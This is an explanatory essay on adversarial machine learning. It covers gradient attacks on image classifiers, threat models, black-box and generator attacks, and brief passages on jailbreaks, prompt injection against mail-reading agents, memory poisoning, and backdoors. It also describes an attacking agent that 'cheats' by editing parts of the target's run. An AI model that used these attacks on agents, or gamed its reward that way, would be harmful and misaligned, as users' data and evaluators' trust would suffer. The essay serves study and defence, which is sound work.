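# Adversarial AI: making learning systems resilient to other AI systems that attack them

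## What it means for one learned system to attack another

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. These systems include spam filters, face recognisers, Go programs and chatbots. An automatic procedure, rather than a person, sets their decision rules by fitting them to examples. Such a system can do very well on ordinary inputs and still fail on an adversarial example, which is an input chosen to make it fail. Often this is an ordinary input with a small change, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels.

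Finding adversarial examples is a search problem, and machines are good at searching. An AI attacker is any algorithm, network, trained policy or software agent that carries out this search, and the target is the learned system it attacks.

### Parameters, loss and gradient

Most targets in this field are neural networks, which are long calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. An image classifier, for example, takes in a list of pixel values and outputs a score for each possible label. Training sets the weights. For each training example, a formula called the loss gives a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over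 many examples.

The loss depends on the input as well as the weights. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, using gradients computed by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient for the pixels, so an attacker who has the weights can hold them fixed and change the image to raise the loss.

### A worked example

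A linear classifier is simple enough to attack with pencil and paper. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score s means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each input by at most 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. This limit is called the perturbation budget and is usually written ε (epsilon).

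To make the classifier label a cat as a dog, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, each by the full 8/255. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.00031, but all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 0.96. An image with a score of 0.5 ends up at −0.46, and the classifier labels it a dog.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the changes are as large as before, but most of them cancel. The sum of n random signs typically has a size of √n (its standard deviation), so the score moves by about √3,072 × 0.00031, or 0.017. The aligned change moves the score √3,072 times as far, or about 55 times. To flip the classification of the same cat, the random change would have to move the score nearly 29 times as far as it typically does, which for practical purposes never happens.

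The ratio, 55 here, depends only on the number of inputs, not on the size of the weights or the budget. It grows with the number of inputs and is about 388 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A test with random noise therefore gives almost no information about how a classifier will fare against an attacker.

The same reasoning carries over to a network that is not linear. Write J for the loss, x for the input and g for the gradient of J with respect to x. For a small change η, the loss rises by roughly

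η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ

The attacker wants this sum as large as possible while no ηᵢ exceeds ε in size. Each term can be maximised on its own, by moving that input the full distance ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ. The result is

η = ε · sign(g)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this method, called the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient computation and one step. It is exact for a linear classifier, where it gives the change worked out above, but approximate for a deep network, and in 2014 it was an open question how good the approximation was.

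On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method raised a neural network's error rate to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits easily. A budget of 0.007 was enough to change a large network's label for a photograph that looked the same to a person. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on digits with random noise added. Those networks still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the adversarial examples, much as expected from the arithmetic.

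### From spam filters to deep networks

Attacks on learned systems are older than deep networks. In January 2004, at a conference on spam at MIT, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learned spam filter could defeat another by learning which words to add to a message to get it through. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried a cruder attack that needed no second filter. They padded a short spam message with random words, making 1,000 versions for each number of added words. The filter SpamBayes accepted all 1,000 versions as legitimate mail when the message was padded with 200 words from a list of common English words, and 269 when the 200 words came from a full dictionary. Another filter, CRM114, accepted none of either kind.

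In *Adversarial Classification*, Domingos (2004) pointed out that nearly all data-mining methods assumed that the source of the data would not react to the classifier, but spammers do.

For some years, researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would withstand attacks where linear ones had failed. Biggio and Roli (2017) describe the end of that hope in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the files because the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one, but they credited the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio's group saw that the gradient also shows an attacker how to change an input to evade a nonlinear classifier.

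*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) tested the idea on PDF malware. The detectors counted keywords in a file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding 5 to 10 keywords got most malicious files past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector could train a substitute on 100 files and attack that instead. The resulting files fooled the real detector almost as often as files made by attacking it directly, an effect called transfer.

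Neural networks at first looked much more robust in these experiments because the attack was poor. The gradient was close to zero over large regions, so the search stalled after a few steps. The search resumed when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each malicious file towards the legitimate ones.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same phenomenon while studying what image networks had learned, and they named it "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see changes in the objects or the background. Instead, for every image they tried, they found changes that a person could hardly see. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise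 with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly.

### Why the weakness exists

Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image would almost never hit. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that scattered pockets could not explain transfer, in which the same adversarial examples can fool networks with different designs and training data. They also changed an image by increasing amounts in the attack direction and found that the network gave wrong answers over long, unbroken ranges.

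Their own explanation was local linearity. Designers make networks nearly linear because such networks are easy to train, but a nearly linear function of thousands of inputs has the problem shown in the worked example. By 2016 this was the generally accepted explanation, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). As one piece of evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near certain stored points, matched the deep network's wrong digit 54.3% of the time when both were wrong.

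Later measurements are evidence against the strict form of this account. Many networks consist of linear pieces, and if the explanation were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the network is less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. This means that linearity is at best part of the explanation, but I don't think it refutes the whole idea, since a single-step attack can succeed whenever the gradient at the start still points roughly the right way at the end.

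It also leaves open why the weights line up with patterns that look like noise to people. Perhaps those patterns do predict the label. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of only 1.6%. The signs of its weights formed a picture that a person would not connect with 3s or 7s, but adding that picture to the images or subtracting it from them raised the error rate to 99%. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2019. They altered images so that a network mistook each for some other class, labelled them with that wrong class, and trained a new network on them. The new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

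In the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, transfer was often weak. Examples made for one small digit-recognition network fooled a slightly larger one 6.6% of the time, and examples made for the larger one fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. This is some evidence that each network has its own quirks, since one would expect strong transfer if all networks relied on the same hidden patterns. It isn't conclusive, because those examples used the smallest change that would work and so only just crossed the decision boundary of the network they were made for.

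A third explanation is that adversarial examples lie far from the training data. Training controls a classifier's score only where there are examples, and elsewhere the score can be almost anything. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a digit network, it confidently classified 98.35% of the images as digits, while the radial basis function network did so for none of them.

Neither of the two obvious defenses, teaching the model what real inputs look like and rejecting inputs that look strange, has worked well. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model to represent the digits themselves as well as their labels, and it still got 97.5% of adversarial examples wrong. Biggio and Roli describe a robot's vision system that rejected any image whose internal representation was far from those of the training images. This helped only against small changes to the image. Larger changes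 made the internal representation indistinguishable from that of the wrong class, even though the image still looked nothing like that class. An input's distance from the training data therefore depends on where it is measured, and an attacker can manipulate that measurement too.

These explanations are compatible. Small changes add up because there are many inputs, certain directions matter because of the hidden patterns, and training alone does not correct the errors because the data has gaps.

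### Four kinds of attacker

The fast gradient sign method is an optimisation algorithm, the simplest kind of AI attacker. It learns nothing from one attack to the next. Stronger versions take many small steps instead of one.

The second kind is a generator network, which is trained to produce outputs that fool the target. Once trained, it can produce a new adversarial example in a single pass, without running a search each time.

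An attacker can also learn by trial and error, which is useful when the target gives no gradient or when the attack takes a series of moves. In this technique, called reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward when things go well, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used reinforcement learning to evade detectors of malicious Windows programs. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes training a policy against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The policy won 97% of its games.

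The fourth kind of attacker is a language-model agent. A language model is a network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. It becomes an agent when it can act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a terminal. An agent can write an attack in plain words, read the target's reply and try something else.

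Language models are also targets of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to give help that it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions in text that has no authority to command it. That text may be in the chat itself or in a web page or email that the model reads.

### Learned systems and ordinary software

Attacking a learned system differs from using AI to break into ordinary software, where the attacker looks for a mistake in the code. Spam filters are open to both kinds of attack. Wittel and Wu mention a buffer overflow in Symantec's Norton AntiSpam, an error in how a component handled memory, which a programmer can fix by rewriting a few lines. When SpamBayes accepts a spam message padded with common words, there is no faulty line to fix, because the program is weighing the good words against the bad as its designers intended.

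FAR.AI's 2023 essay also contrasted learned systems with major operating systems. Security holes that give remote control of a major operating system almost certainly still exist, but finding one had become too hard for most attackers, while fooling a learned system was often easy.

An attack on an agent's learned system can also affect an ordinary computer. An instruction injected into a web page attacks the learned system, but if the agent has a terminal, it may then run a command on the computer.

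## Setting out what the attacker can do

A claim that a system is robust means little unless we know what it is robust against. For example, an attacker who may change every pixel at will can trivially fool any image classifier, as *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) points out. A threat model is a written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, permitted changes and budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is usually either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

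### Item by item

The attacker's goal defines what counts as a successful attack. For a classifier C and an input with true label y, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted from targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer on the adversarial input, C(x_adv) ≠ y. A targeted attack is harder because it requires one particular wrong answer, C(x_adv) = y*. Goals for language models are harder to specify because, as *Position* (2025) argues, these models have no single well-defined task to secure. A program can check whether "the agent sends the contents of this file to an outside address", but a goal such as "the agent misbehaves" is too vague to test.

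An attacker's knowledge can include the system's design, training data and defences. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, because if a defence works only while its workings stay secret, one leak puts the whole system at risk. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes this point about language models.

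Access is what the attacker can see of the running system. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, use three levels:

- With white-box access, the attacker has the parameters and internal states and can compute gradients.
- With black-box access and scores, the attacker sends inputs and gets back a number for each possible label or next word.
- With black-box access and outputs only, the attacker sees just the final label or text.

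The difference in effort can be large. For the 3,072-input image in the earlier example, a white-box attacker gets the gradient from one backward pass. An attacker who sees the scores can estimate it by nudging each input up and then down, which takes 6,144 queries, though more efficient methods need fewer. An attacker who sees only the label learns nothing from most nudges, because the label stays the same until the image crosses a decision boundary. "Gray-box" covers cases in between, such as knowing the network's design but not its weights.

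The next two items are the part of the input that the attacker controls and the changes permitted there. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also ask whether the attacker chooses the starting point or must work from a given one. They distinguish five sets of rules. The first and strictest allows only unnoticeable changes to a given input. The second allows any change that preserves the content, so someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture as long as viewers can still follow the fight. The third lets the attacker build an input from scratch if it looks innocent to a bystander. The fourth also lets the attacker start from scratch, but the input must carry a payload, as spam and malware do. The fifth allows any input, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition and can show the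 camera anything.

The last item is the attacker's budget, which *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) divides into separate limits on queries, computation and time. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs could break it in a day.

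### Who moves first

The formal version is a game with two moves. The defender fixes the parameters θ. Then, for each input x with true label y, the attacker picks the change δ from the permitted set S that makes the loss J as large as possible. The defender's problem is to find

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over ordinary inputs. In the usual test on images, S contains every change smaller than ε, and the tester reports the share of inputs that the attack gets wrong. That share is an average, so a good result guarantees nothing about any particular image.

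In general, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The tester instead runs an attack and takes the worst change it finds. A better attack might find a worse one, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Certificates, which are mathematical proofs about every change in S, give a lower bound.

The order of moves can decide the result. Suppose a mail filter has time to check for only one of two tricks, padding or misspelling. If the spammer has to commit first, the filter checks for the trick in use and stops every message. If the filter is fixed first and the spammer knows which check it runs, every message gets through. In general, an attacker who moves second does at least as well as one who moves first:

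max over attacks of min over defences ≤ min over defences of max over attacks

Gilmer and colleagues explain that an attack that ignores the defender's parameters produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. Several published detectors of adversarial examples looked effective for this reason, until Carlini and Wagner built attacks that took the detectors into account and broke many of them.

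In practice, attackers and defenders often adapt to each other over many rounds. Spammers find ways around a spam filter, for example, and its owners update it. A threat model for such a system should specify how quickly the defender can respond, since a weakness that lasts an hour is less useful to an attacker than one that lasts a year.

### What changes when the attacker is a machine

A person attacking a chatbot may send a few hundred messages. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that uses a language model's gradients to search for text that makes the model comply, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, according to Nasr and colleagues, or 256,000 queries to find a suffix of 20 tokens (word pieces). A person typing one message a minute without stopping would need about 178 days to send that many. A query limit therefore restricts a machine far more than a person, and the threat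 model should state how many queries the attacker can make.

However, the limit has to be defined for a specific system. A website may ban an account after one forbidden upload, but the ban doesn't stop the attacker from practicing on a copy, such as the substitute used against the PDF malware detectors. The budget therefore needs separate entries for queries to the deployed system and for practice on copies or simulations.

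Automated attackers also exploit gaps in the rules. A person asked to write a malicious web page understands that rewriting the target's search tool is out of bounds, but an automated attacker follows only the limits its designers programmed. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacking agent that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. They warn that such agents can "cheat" by editing parts of the target's run that no real attacker could reach. To prevent this, they inserted each attack at a fixed place, checked it with programs and language models, and gave invalid attacks a reward of zero.

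### Three examples

The table gives one possible threat model for each of three systems. The entries for the mail-reading agent largely follow the rules Wallace and colleagues used.

| | Image classifier | Go program | Mail-reading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Win the game | Make the agent send private data to an outside address |
| Knowledge | Everything, including the defence | The program's design and settings | The user's latest request and the original message |
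| Access | White-box | Black-box with scores | Black-box, often with scores |
| Part controlled | Every pixel of a given image | The attacker's own moves | One message or one tool response |
| Permitted changes | At most 8/255 per colour value, staying between 0 and 1 | Legal moves under a named rule set | Text of limited length in the expected format; no changes to privileged files |
| Budget | A stated number of gradient steps and restarts | A stated number of practice games and amount of computing | A stated number of trial runs against the agent |

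Pixel values in the image column must stay between 0 and 1. Otherwise, an attack could make a black pixel darker than black, which no image file can store.

A Go attacker has no original input to stay close to, and it may use any position it can reach by legal moves. The threat model must still specify the scoring rules, because an attacker trained to win will use whatever they allow. It should also fix how long the target may search, since Go programs usually play better when they search further ahead.

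For the mail-reading agent, a privileged file might be the one where the user keeps standing instructions. This threat model lets the attacker see what the user has just asked the agent to do, which a stranger sending an email usually can't. A low attack success rate under that assumption is stronger evidence of safety than the same rate without it. But the model restricts the attacker too much by allowing only one email, since a real sender could write ten.

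### The dispute over small perturbations

Most research on defending image classifiers has used rules like those in the first column, where the attacker is given a randomly drawn image and can change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues objected that these rules don't describe real attackers. They looked for a product or service whose attacker would need to make an unnoticeable change, and found none. The usual example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They also objected to how researchers measure the size of a change, because shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

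Gilmer and colleagues tested the point on handwritten digits. The best defence at the time, by Madry and colleagues, was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and nobody had broken it within that limit. When Gilmer's team left the digits alone and changed the background as much as they liked, the defended network's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, drawing a line across the image at a random angle, required no knowledge of the network and found an error after a median of six queries.

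An attacker can even submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier by increasing the number of errors on ordinary images. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with his colleagues about how important this is. He thought the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method, for example, tries only one point near each image, yet most undefended networks fail there. He suggested weighting errors on ordinary images and errors under attack by how often attackers are present. In one comparison, the defended network's loss of accuracy on ordinary images was justified only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

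Limiting the attacker to small perturbations lets researchers compare defences and prove results about them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended these perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. A small enough change can't turn a cat into a dog, so the correct label stays the same and a computer can score the attack without asking a person. Researchers can rank two defences tested on the same set of perturbations with the same attacks. A proof also needs a precise definition of the allowed changes, which nobody has for "any video that viewers would still enjoy". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) accepts that simplified problems drive progress but advises against relying too heavily on any one of them.

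Gilmer and colleagues have the better argument on security. Researchers hoped that solutions to the toy problem of small perturbations would carry over to other attacks, but by their account the best solutions did not seem to. Still, the need for a precise measure has become clearer since. *Position* reports slow progress on small perturbations, but finds the newer problems with language models even harder to define, solve and evaluate. Robustness to small perturbations is worth measuring, as long as nobody presents the result as evidence that a product is secure.

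### Poisoning and copying

So far the attacker has acted on a finished system through its inputs. The current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also covers attacks during training, called poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the parameters, for instance by supplying a corrupted model for others to build on. Either can plant a backdoor, which makes the system fail whenever an input contains a chosen trigger. The taxonomy classes model extraction, or copying a model by sending it queries, as a privacy attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact copying is impossible, but an attacker can build a model that performs similarly. They note that extraction is often a step towards another attack, since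 someone who learns the design and weights can then use white-box methods. A threat model that assumes only black-box access should therefore specify whether the query budget is large enough to build a useful copy.

### Common faults

Most faults in a threat model leave signs that a reader can check for:

- The permitted changes or the budget are missing. Two careful readers then disagree about whether a given attack counts.
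- The attacker has to move first. The test consists of attacks collected before the defence existed, and almost none of them work.
- The search is too weak. A defence then seems to hold up better against a stronger attacker, which Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if its success rate is lower, the search has probably got stuck.
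- The budget is too small. The success rate is still climbing when the queries run out.
- The defence depends on secrecy. Its success rate holds only until the testers learn how it works.
- The rules leave out an easier route. Someone with the stated goal would not bother with the permitted attack, as with the stop sign.
- The rules allow impossible moves. This shows when someone reads the successful attacks one by one, as Nasr and colleagues did to make sure that none was merely exploiting the scoring.
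- A table ranks success rates from different threat models. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a backdoor that triggers a chosen action and a sticker that merely makes a robot fail at its task, which measure different risks.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) warns that a document read today can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. A test misses this delayed effect if every trial starts with an empty memory and ends with the session. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tested attacks that build up across sessions.

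## Testing classifiers with gradients and generator networks

A tester who owns an image classifier has its weights, so a white-box attack is the natural place to start. The fast gradient sign method is quick, but its single step often fails to produce an adversarial example.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

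xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, J is the loss and y is the true label. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100 and the budget is 8 levels out of 255. The pixel may then take any value from 92 to 108, and if a step carries it to 109, the projection returns it to 108.

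The search begins at a random point within the budget, and the tester can restart it from other random points and keep the worst result. Together, the steps must be long enough to cross the permitted range, which is 2ε wide for each pixel. In some of their tests, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100 each, a total of 2.5ε.

The extra steps make a large difference. The table gives the accuracy of three networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. The networks have the same design, but Mądry and colleagues trained each on different examples.

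| Training images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under the one-step attack | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Images altered by the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Images altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second network fails on every image under PGD, but a tester who tried only the one-step attack would rank it far above the others. The one-step attack makes a narrow set of changes, which the network had learned to recognise.

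Restarting the attack from different points can also lower accuracy. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, a defended network kept 93.2% accuracy after 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

To test whether more restarts would find much higher losses, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The searches ended in different places, but the final losses were nearly the same, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture doesn't cover attacks that ignore gradients, and one of these beat PGD on the same digit network when they measured the size of a change by its overall length instead of by the largest change to any pixel. PGD found almost no adversarial examples, even at sizes that would alter the true digit, but the other attack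 did find some. The network had probably learned to threshold its pixels, which flattens the gradient that PGD follows.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

With PGD, the tester fixes a budget and looks for the worst image within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. Their attack minimises

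‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the sum of the squared pixel changes. Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, before the last layer converts the scores into probabilities. f is positive as long as some other label scores higher than t. With κ set to zero, f stops falling once t's score equals the highest score among the other labels, and the search can then improve only by shrinking the change. A larger κ makes the search continue until t's score is κ above that of every other label.

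The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values by binary search and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each, so one image can take 200,000 gradient evaluations. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they wrote its value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w, which can be any real number.

They chose f after comparing seven candidates, which differed in quality by up to a factor of three. The worst was cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, which earlier papers had recommended most often. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large soon afterward, when the search should keep the change to the image small.

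Carlini and Wagner first used the attack against defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce a smoothed version of a first network's output probabilities. Earlier attacks had succeeded 95% of the time against ordinary networks and 0.5% of the time against distilled ones. With white-box access to the distilled networks, Carlini and Wagner produced a targeted adversarial example for every image they tried.

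These figures are dated, but the methods are still in use. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. Many testers run PGD with the Carlini-Wagner function f in place of the ordinary loss.

### Working without the target's gradient

Attackers outside the company that runs a classifier rarely have the classifier's weights. They can instead train a surrogate, like the substitute for the PDF detector, and hope that attacks on the surrogate also work on the original.

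A poorly chosen surrogate can make a vulnerable network look almost immune to attack. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network directly with seven steps of PGD, its accuracy fell to 50.0%. It scored 64.2% on images made by attacking an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on images made by attacking a copy trained only on ordinary images, close to the 87.3% it scored with no attack.

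The best direct attack does not always transfer best. On the same network, PGD with the Carlini-Wagner f cut accuracy to 46.8% in a direct attack, close to the best result, but only to 78.7% through the independent copy. This is probably because nothing drives the search further once the surrogate misclassifies the image. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that with κ at zero the attack generally produces images close to the decision boundary, and another network's boundary is in a slightly different place. Carlini and Wagner raised κ for this reason, and their high-confidence examples transferred from an undefended network to a distilled one.

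Adding momentum, which means stepping along a running average of recent gradients, also helps the attacker. According to *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019), it speeds up the search and improves transfer. Using several surrogates at once can help too. MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017) was a public contest to attack a defended digit network with public training code and secret weights. PGD on one public network with the same defence left the secret network at 97.79% accuracy, while PGD on three defended copies left it at 93.54%. An undefended surrogate left it at 96.81%, a slightly stronger attack than the single defended surrogate produced, which is the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. It is hard to predict which surrogate will work, so a careful tester tries several.

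Instead of using a surrogate, an attacker can query the target itself. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient by changing each input value in turn, but methods that reuse estimates from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels need fewer queries. Square Attack recolours randomly placed squares of the image and keeps each change that worsens the true label's score, without estimating a gradient. It reduced the network's accuracy to 88.25% on the second leaderboard, which MadryLab opened when it released the secret weights. A PGD search with 100 steps and 50 restarts had reduced accuracy only to 89.62%, even though it used the weights, which Square Attack doesn't need.

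An attacker who sees only the target's label can still search along its decision boundary. HopSkipJumpAttack starts from an image the target already misclassifies and uses a binary search between that image and the original to find a point on the boundary. The attacker then tries small random moves from that point, notes which ones give the wrong label, and averages them to estimate which way the boundary faces. A step in that direction followed by another binary search brings the image closer to the original. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues describe a contest built around attacks of this type, in which entrants had to fool many defences using few queries and only the final decision.

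### Attackers that are networks themselves

All these methods start again from nothing for each new image, whereas a generator network does its searching during training.

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a generator g to turn an image x into one that a frozen classifier f assigns to a chosen label t. For each training image, the loss is

β · ‖g(x) − x‖ + ‖f(g(x)) − r(f(x), t)‖

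The first term penalises changes to the image. In the second, r takes the classifier's original output, raises the value for t to 1.5 times the highest value and rescales the result. The generator therefore has to make the classifier rank t first and keep the other labels in their original order, which discourages large changes. The classifier's weights stay fixed, but the gradient passes back through them to the generator.

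One generator design made a digit classifier with 98.6% accuracy assign the chosen label to 66.6% of images when β was 0.01 and to 91.4% when β was 0.001. The digits looked noticeably less like the originals at the lower β. Baluja and Fischer also trained 20 generators against a leading classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The 12 that redrew the whole image succeeded on between 56.6% and 92.1% of the test images. The eight that only added a pattern to the image were less reliable, and two of them, which aimed for "volcano", succeeded on 0.2% and 0.0% of images.

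Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a third network. Their system, AdvGAN, follows the design of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The AdvGAN generator G outputs a change to be added to the image, and its loss has three terms:

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

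- L_adv is the target's own loss for the wrong label t on the altered image x + G(x). It is low when the target answers t.
- L_GAN measures how well the discriminator separates altered images from originals, and it pushes the generator towards changes that look natural.
- L_hinge is max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c), averaged over the images. It costs nothing until the change is larger than c.

The full loss gave a success rate of 98.3% on digits with a budget of 0.3. The rate fell to 91.1% without the discriminator and to 86.2% with a plain size penalty similar to Baluja and Fischer's. AdvGAN reached 99.3% on a CIFAR-10 classifier. All these attacks needed the target's weights for training but not afterwards.

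AdvGAN can also attack a black-box target by training a surrogate on the target's outputs. When Xiao and colleagues trained the surrogate once, on ordinary images, only 10.3% of attacks on one CIFAR-10 classifier succeeded. When they alternated between training the generator and updating the surrogate with the target's outputs for the generator's latest images, the success rate rose to 78.5%. A surrogate trained only on ordinary images can be quite wrong about the altered images used in the attack.

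Other generators from those years achieved similar results. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a black-box attacker network by Hayes and Danezis that cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 91.4% to 6.8%. *AdvGAN++* (2019) fed the target's internal features to the generator and reported higher success rates than AdvGAN. Nearly all of these targets were small, undefended networks, so the figures have little bearing on modern systems.

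### What a generator buys, and what it costs

Suppose a tester needs adversarial versions of a million images. Running a 100-step search on each image takes 100 million gradient evaluations, each with a forward and a backward pass through the target. Using a generator requires training it first, then running one forward pass per image, or a million in total.

Training a generator can take little compute. Baluja and Fischer trained each ImageNet generator for 6,400 steps on batches of 20 images, or 128,000 images in all. A 100-step search would use that many gradient evaluations on 1,280 images, so the generator saves compute soon after that, leaving aside the compute needed to run it. A full Carlini-Wagner search can use more than 128,000 gradient evaluations on a single image. Xiao and colleagues found that, not counting training, AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial digits in under 0.01 seconds,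 while the fast gradient sign method took 0.06 seconds and the optimisation attack took over three hours.

However, each of Baluja and Fischer's generators targets one label. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet labels would take about 128 million training images, more than the million-image search the generators were meant to replace.

Generators also work much less well against classifiers they were not trained to attack. One digit generator succeeded on 82.5% of images against its own target but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four other classifiers, one of which differed from the target only in its random starting weights. Training the generator against three classifiers at once raised its success against the two left out of training, from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%. Even so, a defender who retrains the classifier may still leave the attacker with a mostly useless generator.

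A search also has the advantage that the tester can extend it when it fails on an image, by running 200 steps instead of 20 or by starting again from a different point. A generator produces only one output per image, which makes it a poor tool for measuring robust accuracy, because an image it fails on may still have an adversarial version that the generator was never trained to find.

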